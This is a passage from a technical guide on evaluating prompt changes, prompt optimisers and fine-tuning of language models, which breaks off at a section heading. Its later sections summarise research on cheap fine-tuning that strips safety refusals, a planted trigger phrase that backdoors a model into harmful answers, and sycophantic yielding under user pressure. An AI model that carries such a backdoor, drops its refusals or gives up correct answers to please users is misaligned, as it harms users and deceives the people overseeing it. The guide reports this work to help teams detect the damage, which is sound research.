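Kutomanov measured how many simple rules GPT-4o mini could follow at once. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were independent and a program could check every replacement. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 percent of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. At 95 percent accuracy, an answer that applied 37 rules once each would be entirely correct only 15 percent of the time, if errors were independent.

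The model is old and the task is artificial, but Kutomanov's review describes similar declines with more natural instructions. In the IFScale benchmark, 20 models had to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, and the best model included 68 percent of them when given all 500. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every answer broke at least one, whatever the format or position of the list. In a study by Harada and colleagues, a judge model passed 65.7 percent of answers to prompts with ten instructions, but a program that checked the same requirements passed only 21.3 percent. A team that relies on a judge model may therefore miss the decline.

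Newer models seem to need fewer instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old lines had conflicted with other instructions. A request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", and the model had to work out which to follow. Coding tests may not detect a change in tone or caution, but the result is still a good reason to test removing old lines as well as new ones after a change of model.

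### How automatic prompt optimisers work

An automatic optimiser repeats the cycle of testing and rewriting without a person. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a typical procedure:

1. Run the current prompt on a set of training items and collect the failures.
2. Give the prompt and the failures to a second model, and ask it to analyse what went wrong and write several revised prompts.
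3. Score the revisions on separate validation items and keep the best.
4. Repeat, in this case up to three times.
5. Score the final prompt on test items that played no part in the search.

Optimisers differ mainly in what they change and how they search. GEPA has a model explain the failures before it rewrites the prompt. It also keeps every prompt that does best on some part of the validation items, so later prompts can reuse wording from one that is good only at refusals. MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions and collects worked examples that the model got right. It then uses a statistical method to predict which untried combinations will score well, and tests those next. SIMBA compares good and bad attempts at the same items and turns the differences into rules or examples. BootstrapFewShot only adds worked examples, without changing the instructions.

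Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six prompt optimisers on eight models. The starting prompt was one sentence asking for the best move, and the test set was 559 chess puzzles that the optimisers had not used. The largest gain came from SIMBA, which raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3 to 33.9 percent. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve with any, and BootstrapFewShot cut its accuracy from 31.7 to 23.2 percent. GEPA was the most consistent optimiser, raising average accuracy for six models, but most of its gains were under 2 points. Some of those small gains might disappear on a new set of puzzles. The significance tests compared only three runs per condition on the same puzzles, so they leave out the uncertainty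 from the choice of puzzles.

A prompt optimiser can also produce negative flips. Mitra and Mahmud (2026, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*) built one that records every flip and tested it on five benchmarks. On a test about hearsay in American law, the optimised prompt for GPT-4o mini corrected 8 of the 49 held-out items but got 9 wrong that the original had got right, even though its score on the validation items had risen by 12 points. Across 17 optimised prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on held-out ones. Of the 12 prompts that gained on validation items, three did worse than the original on held-out items.

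They also gave the optimiser a list of the items its last edit had fixed or broken. In an exploratory comparison on the hearsay test, this reduced the number of flips by about 40 percent but did not improve held-out accuracy.

On other tasks, the gain also shrinks but doesn't disappear. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimised prompt raised an agent's average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks, which covered topics absent from the optimisation data. This gain was smaller than the gain on the 24 validation tasks.

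### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

An optimised prompt may contain general advice about the task, or corrections for one model's habits. Lesort and colleagues distinguished the two by giving the best prompt from each of seven models to the other models. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, made five of the seven others worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only choose from a list of legal moves, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5 to 17.6 percent, more than any optimiser achieved on DeepSeek directly.

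These figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each prompt for its score on the same 559 puzzles they used to test the transfer. Gains on puzzles also carried over poorly to play. In short games against a chess engine, optimised prompts did not, on average, improve three models' moves by a statistically significant amount.

Two other studies also had mixed results. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for sorting the messages of a group chat into separate conversations. Prompts that consistently helped Qwen3.5-9B sometimes made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) found that prompts transferred better on questions about images. On Qwen3.5-4B, prompts optimised on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt a rival optimiser had made for Qwen3.5-4B, but at least 1.9 points lower than the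 study's own prompt for that model. An optimised prompt is therefore a reasonable starting point for a new model, but the team has to test it on that model like any other candidate.

### The winner's curse

Part of the gap between validation and held-out gains comes from choosing the prompt with the highest validation score. That prompt usually scores highest because it is good, because chance raised its score, or both, and the effect of chance does not carry over to new items. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the *winner's curse*.

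When a team picks the top-scoring of several prompts, its score tends to overstate how good it is, and the overstatement can be large even when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose a team scores 20 equally good prompts on 200 items, and any two of them get different results on 10 percent of the items. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 0.10/200, or a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Each prompt contributes half the variance, so the chance error specific to one prompt has a standard deviation of 2.2/√2, or 1.6 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will look on average about 1.87 × 1.6, or 3 points, better than it is. The overstatement would be 1.6 points with four prompts and 4 points with a hundred. Using four times as many items would halve each figure.

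For the help desk, with 400 items and 14 percent disagreement, the best of 20 drafts would on average score about 2.5 points above the old prompt even if no draft was actually better. The new prompt's measured gain was 3.0 points. If the engineers wrote many drafts and kept the one that scored highest on the suite, most of that gain could be due to chance.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the general formula, which also covers prompts that differ, and measure the effect in working optimisers. They used GEPA to improve a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B with 16 validation items, then tested the result on 600 items that GEPA had not used. TREC tests sorting questions by type, and Banking77 tests sorting bank customers' requests.

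| Task | Gain on 16 validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | +38.8 points | +19.2 points |
| Banking77 | +18.8 points | +1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the gains on the validation and held-out items differed by at most 3 points in runs of the same length. More validation items made the reported gain more accurate but did not make GEPA's prompts better on the held-out items. In simpler loops, where older Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, a larger validation set led to better prompts on TREC but not on GSM8K.

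Requiring stronger evidence before accepting each rewrite did not solve the problem. On TREC with 16 items, a loop that accepted only changes passing a McNemar test ended 7 to 12 points below one that accepted any change that raised the score. Differences measured on so few items are rarely significant, so the stricter loop rejected real improvements along with false ones.

Choosing between finished prompts has the same problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on MMLU-Pro. On the maths questions, with prompts found by random search, the winning prompt's score averaged 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of this gap would exist without the winner's curse, because the reference is close to the average score of all the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt should beat the average. When they chose the winner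 on half the items and scored it on the other half, its score was still 1.5 points above the reference. This suggests that roughly half of the 3.1 points came from luck.

### Overfitting, and a held-out set used once

An optimiser can also overfit its prompt to the items it receives as feedback. Mitra and Mahmud showed this by giving their optimiser the test items as feedback. Accuracy on those items reached 95.3 percent, compared with 73.4 percent when the optimiser did not receive them.

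Engineers who edit a prompt by hand do the same thing as an optimiser, only more slowly, when they read the failed items, add a line for each, and keep whatever raises the score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that a separate evaluation set is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the items. Using the items to choose the prompt is enough to bias the score.

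The remedy for both problems is to choose the prompt on one set of items, then score the winner and the old prompt on a held-out set. The team can use the held-out set for only one such test. If it dislikes the result, edits the prompt and tries again on the same items, it is using them to choose, so the scores on them become inflated too and it needs fresh items for the next final test. Running all 20 drafts on the held-out set and picking the best would bring back the full winner's curse.

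Hu and Tang tried a small version of this check on loops with 16 selection items. They scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 unused items, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a 3-point gain, so the held-out set has to be as large as any other test for a difference of that size.

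An optimiser can produce a different prompt each time it runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite averaged 29.1 percent with the prompts from three runs of COPRO, another of the optimisers that Lesort and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A team therefore needs several complete runs to judge whether an optimiser is worth using, although one held-out test is enough to judge a finished prompt.

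### Soft prompts

Soft prompt tuning trains input vectors instead of searching for better words, so it can adjust the input far more freely than a text edit can. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, 100 trained vectors contain 409,600 values, equal to about 0.005 percent of the weight count of an 8-billion-weight model. A written prompt of the same length can only use 100 tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

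Training starts from random vectors or from the vectors of ordinary words. The software puts them in front of an example, calculates the model's probability of giving the right response, and works out how a small change to each of the 409,600 values would affect that probability. It then adjusts all the values slightly to make the right response more likely, and repeats this many times over the training examples.

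Most of the procedure for testing text prompts also applies to soft prompts, including fixed settings, flip counts by category and a held-out set. Line-by-line ablation is an exception because a soft prompt has no lines to remove. If the model gets worse at handling unanswerable questions, the team has to look for the cause in the training examples, change them, and train again.

Soft prompts need repeated training runs, as fine-tuning does. Two runs on the same examples can produce different vectors if they start from different values or see the examples in a different order, and the resulting prompts may fail on different items. Comparing one trained soft prompt with the old text prompt shows how good that set of vectors is, but not whether another training run would work as well. To find that out, a team needs several runs with different random starts, each tested on the full suite.

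### When no answer is right or wrong

A prompt change can alter answers without changing which items pass. Both help-desk prompts passed the same 298 items, but the new prompt's replies might be colder, longer or more inclined to recommend an expensive plan. The team can measure a specific difference directly, for instance by comparing reply lengths in words. If it doesn't know which differences to look for, it can test whether the answers have shifted at all.

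Comparing one old answer with one new one is no use, because two answers to the same prompt also differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole samples:

1. Sample k answers to an input with the old prompt and k with the new one.
2. Convert each answer to an *embedding*, a list of numbers calculated by another model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
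3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of old answers, and of every old answer with every new one.
4. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.
5. Mix all 2k answers together, divide them at random into an "old" and a "new" group, and calculate the divergence again. Repeat this many times.

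If the prompt made no difference, the real division is equivalent to another random division. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random divisions and c is how many of them had a divergence at least as large as the real one. The number of answers per prompt limits how strong the evidence can be. Six answers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so three answers per prompt can't support a p-value below about 5 percent. With ten answers per prompt, there are 184,756 possible divisions.

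Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question after assigning them various roles. They expected medical roles such as doctor or nurse to make little difference, and roles such as comedian or child to change the answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant, and five of the eight tests of other roles were. The seven smaller models didn't show this pattern, with 7 of 28 tests significant for medical roles and 6 of 28 for the others. GPT-4's divergence was 0.22 for the doctor and 0.32 for the comedian, but only the comedian's was significant. A divergence above zero is therefore normal even without a detectable change, so the comparison with random divisions is necessary.

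The method can only detect differences that the embedding captures. Changing "refundable" to "non-refundable" in a reply reverses its meaning but may barely change its embedding. Rauba and colleagues also found that changes were harder to detect in longer inputs and that the results depended on the embedding model.

The test covers one input at a time, so running it on 400 items would need a severe correction for multiple comparisons. A team can instead add up the divergences over a category and shuffle the answers within each item, which gives a single p-value for the category. If that value is small, people should read a sample of old and new answers side by side without knowing which prompt produced them, because the test can detect a shift but doesn't measure whether customers would welcome it.

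## How to measure the effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on the task in the training data while damaging behaviour that the data don't cover. Measuring its effect requires the same paired comparisons and held-out items as measuring the effect of a prompt change, but also a wider range of tests and, for many questions, more than one training run.

### What to compare, and on which items

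Suppose the fictional help-desk team fine-tunes its model on 2,000 examples of correct JSON extraction, and the fine-tuned model passes 90 of the 100 extraction items. Before fine-tuning, the model passed 72 with the old prompt and 88 with the new one. The gain is 18 points over the old prompt but only 2 over the new prompt, and a 2-point difference could easily be noise.

The fair comparison for a fine-tuned model is the original model with the best prompt the team can write, because that is what the team could use instead. The prompt can include a few of the training examples as worked examples. A prompt is easier to write, undo and move to another model, and many of the things a model learns from fine-tuning, such as an output format, can also be requested in a prompt. In Commey's tests, a fuller system prompt raised Llama 3's extraction from 0 to 28 of 30 cases. If someone had fine-tuned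 that model and compared it only with the original under the bare prompt, they would have attributed all of that gain to the training.

The team still has to test the original model with the old prompt, since customers use that version now and will notice if anything gets worse. If the fine-tuned model also comes with a new prompt, the team should test it with both prompts, or it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, kept the prompt the same before and after training for this reason. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning gave answers with the most harmful grade to between 0 and 5.5 percent of harmful requests, depending only on the prompt format.

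Each version then needs four kinds of test. For the JSON training, they might look like this:

| Kind of test | Example items | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Emails unlike any in the training data | The model has memorised examples |
| General abilities | Billing questions, summaries, simple arithmetic | The model has lost skills it had before |
| Safety and refusals | Requests for another customer's records, some of them asking for JSON | The model has become less cautious |
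| Opposite of the trained behaviour | Questions that need a plain sentence; emails that contain no order | The model answers everything in JSON, or invents an order to fill the fields |

Teams most often leave out the last kind, because nobody thinks of it as part of the task. They can find it by asking when the trained behaviour would be wrong. Examples are legitimate requests for a model trained to refuse, and questions that need a long answer for a model trained to be brief.

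### Why one training run is one measurement

As with soft prompts, two fine-tuning runs on the same data with the same settings produce two different models. Testing one of them on more items gives a more precise score for that model, but it can't show how the next run would turn out.

If a team trains R models in the same way and averages their effects, the variance of the average has two parts:

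Var(mean effect) = τ²/R + v

Here τ is the standard deviation between runs, and v is the variance due to the choice of items. Adding items reduces only v. If τ is 2 points and the team trains three models, the standard error can't fall below 2/√3, or about 1.2 points, however many items the team uses. The table shows the total standard error, in points, if 400 items contribute 1.9 points, as in the help desk's prompt comparison.

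| Training runs | 400 items | 4,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Going from three runs to ten helps a lot with 4,000 items, but it hardly helps with 400, because the items are the main source of error when there are so few.

The uncertainty is somewhat larger than the table shows, because a team has to estimate τ from the same few runs. With three runs, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. That is 5 points to either side, even with unlimited items. With five runs, it's about 2.5 points.

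The spread between training runs doesn't matter to a team that has trained one model and only wants to know whether to use it, because the weights are fixed and the team is testing the same model customers will get. The spread matters when the claim is about the training data or the method ("these transcripts improve billing answers"), or when the team will retrain every month. A team that trains five models and keeps the best one also has to score that model on fresh items, because the highest of five scores tends to be an overestimate (the winner's curse).

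Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety results vary between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each. They repeated each training run with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Then they gave every saved model 440 requests that it should have refused and used a judge model to count how many it fulfilled.

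The spread was widest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the five models, trained identically except for the seed, fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the requests. Some of this 9-point spread came from random sampling of the answers, because the test used a temperature of 0.7. With 440 items and these rates, sampling gives each score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five scores that differed only because of sampling would typically span 4.6 points or less. The models themselves probably differed too, though by less than 9 points.

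When Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times, the fine-tuned models also varied more than the untouched ones. Given the same request, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one answer and complied in another, writing racist abuse. An A/A test on the baseline alone can therefore underestimate the noise, so the team should also run one on the fine-tuned model.

Training a model repeatedly can be inexpensive. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the Alpaca data and $37.95 to fine-tune it on the Dolly data.

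### Safety after harmless training

Qi and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning for one pass through ordinary instruction data that contained nothing intentionally harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
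|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8 percent with 250 examples mixed into Alpaca, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore didn't lower the rate, which stayed about four times as high as before training. Safety declined consistently more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories, so a safety test that covers only one or two subjects could miss most of the damage.

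These models are long out of date, but Fraser and colleagues saw the same effect in newer ones. Training on either dataset made both of their open models substantially more likely to fulfil harmful requests, and further passes through the data either left the effect unchanged or increased it.

They also ran a control that other teams could copy. They trained Llama on the same questions from the two datasets, but replaced the human answers with Llama's own. If the mechanics of training, such as the compressed weights or the added matrices, had caused the damage, this control should have done just as much. It did much less, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore came mostly from the human answers, which differ in content or style from what Llama would have written.

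Unlike the open models, GPT-4o mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI's log showed a check against its usage policies before the new model became available, and OpenAI may have had other safeguards that outsiders can't see. Results from open models therefore don't predict whether fine-tuning through a hosted service will increase or reduce harmful answers. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's harmful answers were sometimes worse than any from the original model, and included a threat to kill the user. Counting refusals alone would not have revealed this. For a help desk, disclosing another customer's postcode and disclosing their full payment history are both failures, but a team would want to know which one the training had made more common.

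The help desk's 60 refusal items would probably be enough to detect a jump as large as those in the table, but probably not a rise of 5 points. A team that fine-tunes will therefore often need more refusal items than one that only edits prompts.

### Counting what a model has lost

When new training makes a model lose earlier abilities, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. Negative flips, which are questions the model answered correctly before the training but not after, measure it better than an average score does, because newly learned facts can offset forgotten ones in the average.

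In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a language model's accuracy can stay almost the same after an update while many individual results change. They trained LoRA adapters for several tasks on Llama 1, then trained new ones in the same way on Llama 2. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 72.74 to 72.91 percent. But 10.27 percent of the items went from right to wrong (negative flips), which means that about 10.44 percent went from wrong to right (positive flips) and about a fifth of all the results changed.

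This comparison mixes the effect of the new base model with random variation from retraining. Training a second set of adapters on Llama 1 with another seed would have shown how many flips retraining causes by itself. That number could be large, as it was for Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers.

Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent the flips. They trained another adapter to copy the new model's predictions where the adapter was already right and the old model's where the adapter was wrong. This cut the negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.27 to 6.10 percent and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent. Part of the reduction comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to get fewer formerly correct items wrong. Copying a weak old model can lower accuracy. Microsoft's Phi 1 got only 3.4 percent right on school maths, and copying it lowered its successor's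 accuracy from 30.0 to 27.0 percent.

A count of negative flips can also mislead. The net loss in accuracy is the negative flips minus the positive ones, so negative flips can never be fewer than the net loss. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, Qwen 2 7B's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 46.2 to 39.7 percent, and that 9.1 percent of the problems flipped from right to wrong. It treats the gap between 9.1 and the net loss of 6.5 as support for forgetting. But the gap is just the roughly 2.6 percent of problems that flipped from wrong to right, and these figures don't show what caused the flips.

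On multiple-choice tests, some flips are lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of these. If a test has k options and a model has accuracy a, they assume that it guesses whenever it doesn't know, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all items. The expected share of chance flips is

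(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent after fine-tuning. The formula estimates that lucky guesses made up 6.7 percent of items before training, and that 30 percent of those, or 2 percent of all items, would flip to wrong by chance. If 10 percent of items flipped to wrong, 8 percent would count as forgetting. (The paper's worked example gives about 6 percent, which doesn't match the formula.) The correction is probably too small, because the model will usually guess again on a question it guessed at before, and a guess has a 75 percent chance of being wrong, not 30. An A/A test on the untouched model measures chance flips without any assumption about guessing.

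Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subjects. They compared widely used released models with the versions those models had started from. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than earlier research had led them to expect, and it tended to be lower in larger models. Models forgot the most about culture, while they often improved at maths and logic. Unlike most of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct forgot a lot in many subjects. The developers of these models were experienced and had strong reasons to limit forgetting, so a team fine-tuning for the first time may not do as well.

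Some apparent forgetting is a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in programming might answer a question about American presidents and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer inside the code, so the harness had trouble extracting it. Showing the model a few worked examples reduced the problem. It is worth trying this before concluding that the model has lost knowledge, because a better prompt can change how the model answers but can't restore a lost fact. Customers who get the model with its normal prompt are still given an equally bad answer, whichever the cause.

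### Side effects in code models

Code is a good place to look for side effects of fine-tuning, because programs can check many of its properties separately. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that has two models write Python for the same tasks, ten times each. It runs unit tests for correctness, uses standard analysis programs to find faults such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and compares speed and memory use on tasks that both models solved.

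The table shows how many percentage points CodeLlama 7B's scores changed after it was fine-tuned on Kotlin exercises. Positive numbers are improvements. HumanEval+ has 164 short algorithm problems in Python, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks closer to everyday programming.

| Property of the Python code | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Freedom from syntax errors | −12.9 | −0.7 |
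| Freedom from unnecessary "else" statements | +16.2 | +1.9 |

Correctness improved slightly on both benchmarks, so a team that looked only at the unit tests would have missed the rise in syntax errors. Abbassi and colleagues suggest that Kotlin's syntax interfered with Python's. This is plausible, and DeepSeek-Coder also made more syntax errors after the same training (by 1.0 and 3.4 points). But the researchers tested only one downloaded model of each kind, so they couldn't separate the effect of the Kotlin data from random variation in a single training run. The large loss also appeared on only one of the two benchmarks.

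Harmon and colleagues also tested *merging*, which combines the weights of several models into one without further training. CodeLlama merged with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, lost 18.7 points of correctness on HumanEval+ but gained 6.7 on BigCodeBench. DeepSeek-Coder merged with other programming models gained 26.0 points on HumanEval+ and 2.0 on BigCodeBench. Developers sometimes merge a fine-tuned model with its original to recover lost abilities, but they found that merging doesn't do this reliably. A merged model therefore needs the same full set of tests as any other candidate.

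### Predicting forgetting from a distance

Nobody can test every ability a model might have lost, so a cheap warning sign would be useful. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose measuring how far training has moved the model's outputs on the new task. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ),

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to input x, and π(y | x) is the same for the fine-tuned model. The sum covers all possible responses, and the result is averaged over inputs from the new task. Suppose a model used two equally correct layouts for a record half the time each. If training shifts them to 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is 0.02. If it shifts them to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.51, although every answer is still right.

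Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, the reinforcement-learning versions had lost less performance on those benchmarks than the supervised ones. Across both methods, a curve based only on the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

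They investigated the reason in a much smaller network that sorted images of digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many different sets of answers could be perfect. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation. When they chose training labels that were all correct but as close as possible to what the network already tended to answer, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from its training data. The model learns from its own responses, which are never very far from what it already tended to produce, while supervised data can come from anywhere. This fits Fraser and colleagues' result, in which training a model on its own answers harmed its safety much less than training it on human ones.

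Later evidence is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and lost performance was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only 27 percent of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation on one dataset, but on another, larger divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation was calculated from six models, so neither result is firm. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised training and reinforcement learning in the released models they examined.

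Some of the disagreement probably comes from where the divergence is measured. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores run from 0 to 1, the average score on a test can't change by more than the average of √(2 × KL). The guarantee requires measuring the divergence on that test's inputs, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old model on the new task protects old abilities only when the new and old inputs are similar. The guarantee is also loose, since a divergence of 0.02 still allows the average score to fall by 0.2.

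A team that can read its model's token probabilities could use the divergence to decide which of several training runs to test first, measuring it on billing questions and refusals as well as on extraction. The divergence can't replace the tests, because a large one may be harmless, as with the two layouts, and a small one may accompany a serious drop in performance.

### Training against one behaviour can damage its opposite

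Language models often give up a correct answer when a user objects, a behavior called *sycophancy*. Developers train against it, but a model should still change its answer when the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures both behaviors. After a model answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. This measured unsupported yielding, which should be rare. After a model answered incorrectly, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right answer. This measured justified updating, which should be common.

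Researchers fine-tuned four open models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In one version of the training, the preferred reply always kept a correct answer under pressure. On EX-FEVER, a collection of claims to check against sources, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported yielding by 32.9 points. It also reduced justified updating by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when the user presented it as their own view. A test suite that covered only the trained behaviour would have shown a large improvement and missed that the model had mostly become less willing to change its answers, even when the evidence justified it.

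Training for justified updating could cause the reverse problem. On AQuA, a set of maths problems, the training raised Llama 3.1's justified updating by 15.0 points when the evidence came as a note, but it also raised unsupported yielding by 11.7 points.

Training on both behaviours together worked better, but not in every case. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, Llama 3.1 yielded 46.9 points less and updated at least 13.5 points more, so the two goals can be compatible. On AQuA, the same joint training increased yielding by 11.1 points. Qwen3 8B rarely yielded before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four datasets, so such training can worsen a model that already behaves well.

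The two rates are weak before-and-after measures because training can change which questions they count. Yielding is counted only on questions the model first got right, and updating only on those it first got wrong. On EX-FEVER, the training against yielding lowered Llama's first-answer accuracy by 7.1 points, which changed the set of questions behind each rate. A team can avoid this problem by writing the same first answer into the conversation for every version of the model.

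The help desk could use pairs of test items. For example, in the first item, a customer insists without giving a reason that an invoice is wrong, and the assistant should keep to the correct total. In the second, the customer points to a discount in the contract that the assistant missed, and the assistant should correct itself. If the team passes a pair only when both replies are right, an assistant can't do well by always refusing to change its answer or always giving in.

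### Behaviours that change together

Sometimes the side effect has no obvious connection to the training. Earlier studies found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on requests unrelated to programming, and that training for warmth could increase sycophancy. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed one way such links can form.

They first trained Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss 20B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits. One such character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. After this training, neither model showed either trait. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one trait, such as the rubber-duck style, and tested for the other.

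The trait missing from the second stage rose from 0 percent of answers to between 23 and 93 percent, across three characters and both models. Without the documents, the second stage left it at 0. Training Qwen on a trait that only resembled the character's, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the missing trait in at most 10 percent of answers. Links could also form chains. When one set of documents linked the duck style to discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky, training on the duck style alone made Qwen recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers.

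The controls are convincing evidence that the documents created the links. The exact percentages are less certain, because each is based on ten questions and the error bars include variation between repeated answers but not between repeated training runs. Hahm and colleagues built the links on purpose, with many documents about one character, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training data contain something similar.

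A team that fine-tunes someone else's model could miss such a link, because the untouched model's answers showed no sign of it and the fine-tuning data looked harmless. Prompting offers a partial check. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the Qwen model to show the first trait, the second appeared in 45 to 56 percent of answers, depending on the character. A team needs a prompted model anyway for a fair comparison, and can use it as an early warning. Before any training, the team can prompt the untouched model for the behaviour it wants and read a varied sample of answers for unrequested behaviour.

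Reading a fine-tuned model's outputs won't reveal every change in its behavior. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers only when a request ended with three particular words. Its answers received the highest harmfulness rating on 4.2 percent of harmful requests without those words, close to the original model's 1.8 percent, and on 63.3 percent of the same requests with them. The researchers planted this behavior deliberately, but the result is a reason to know where training data came from.

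### When the number improves and the behaviour does not

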